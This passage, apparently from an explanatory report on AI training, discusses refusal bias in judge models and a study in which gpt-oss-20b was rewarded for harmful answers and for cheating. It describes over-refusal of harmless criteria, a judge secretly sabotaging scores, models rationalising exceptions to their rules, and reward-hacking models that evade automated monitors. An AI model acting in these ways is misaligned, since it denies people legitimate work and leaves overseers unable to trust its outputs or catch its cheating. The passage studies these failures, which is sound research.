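$d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and $c$ measures its overall bias against refusing, whether or not a request is safe. Across the eight priorities, the choice of system prompt changed $c$ much more than $d'$. Average $c$ was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing.

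With $d'$ held at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, that change in $c$ raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. If a judge treated criteria the same way, and 10 of every 1,000 criteria were harmful, the stricter prompt would on average catch less than one more harmful criterion and refuse about 27 more harmless ones. Whether a judge would do so is very uncertain, because the study covers requests to chatbots and tested its three leading models on at most 30 requests per condition. Still, the estimate is a reason for the company to measure wrongful refusals before adding a warning to the judge's prompt.

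A judge that refuses to apply a criterion should do so openly, by returning no score, identifying the criterion and leaving the decision to a person. If it instead gave low scores to the replies that satisfy the criterion, neither the company nor the teacher would learn of the objection, and the policy model would train on scores that follow nobody's written criteria. Anthropic's constitution prohibits this for Claude, which may decline to help with training data or ask for clarification but may not secretly corrupt the data.

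### When the reward contradicts a model's character

If a bad criterion does get through, the policy model's own values might be a last safeguard. Developers often train models to have a stable character, and a model taught to avoid harm might resist a reward for causing it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They first trained it on constitutions with five rules, including to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking some of them.

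In one experiment, researchers rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and had a judge reward full answers. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this type rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with character training had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 their rate was about the same as the original's. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. Models that learned a constitution without the rule against harm were about as resistant, so the resistance didn't come from that rule.

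Character training had a clearer effect on how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. The models kept the higher rule but decided that the case fell outside it, which is also a weakness of preemption.

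The second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. On some tasks, automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Some effects of the character training survived, as these models still cheated less on simple written tasks unlike those in training, and they lied little more after the first experiment than before it. Khursheed and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference. A larger model with more thorough character training might keep its trained character longer.

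An instruction hierarchy gives a model grounds to disobey an instruction. A reward falls outside that hierarchy because it changes the weights that determine what the model will obey. A company can instruct its AI tutor never to humiliate a pupil, but if the reward model gives mockery higher scores, training may make the tutor less likely to follow that order or teach it to find reasons why the order doesn't apply.
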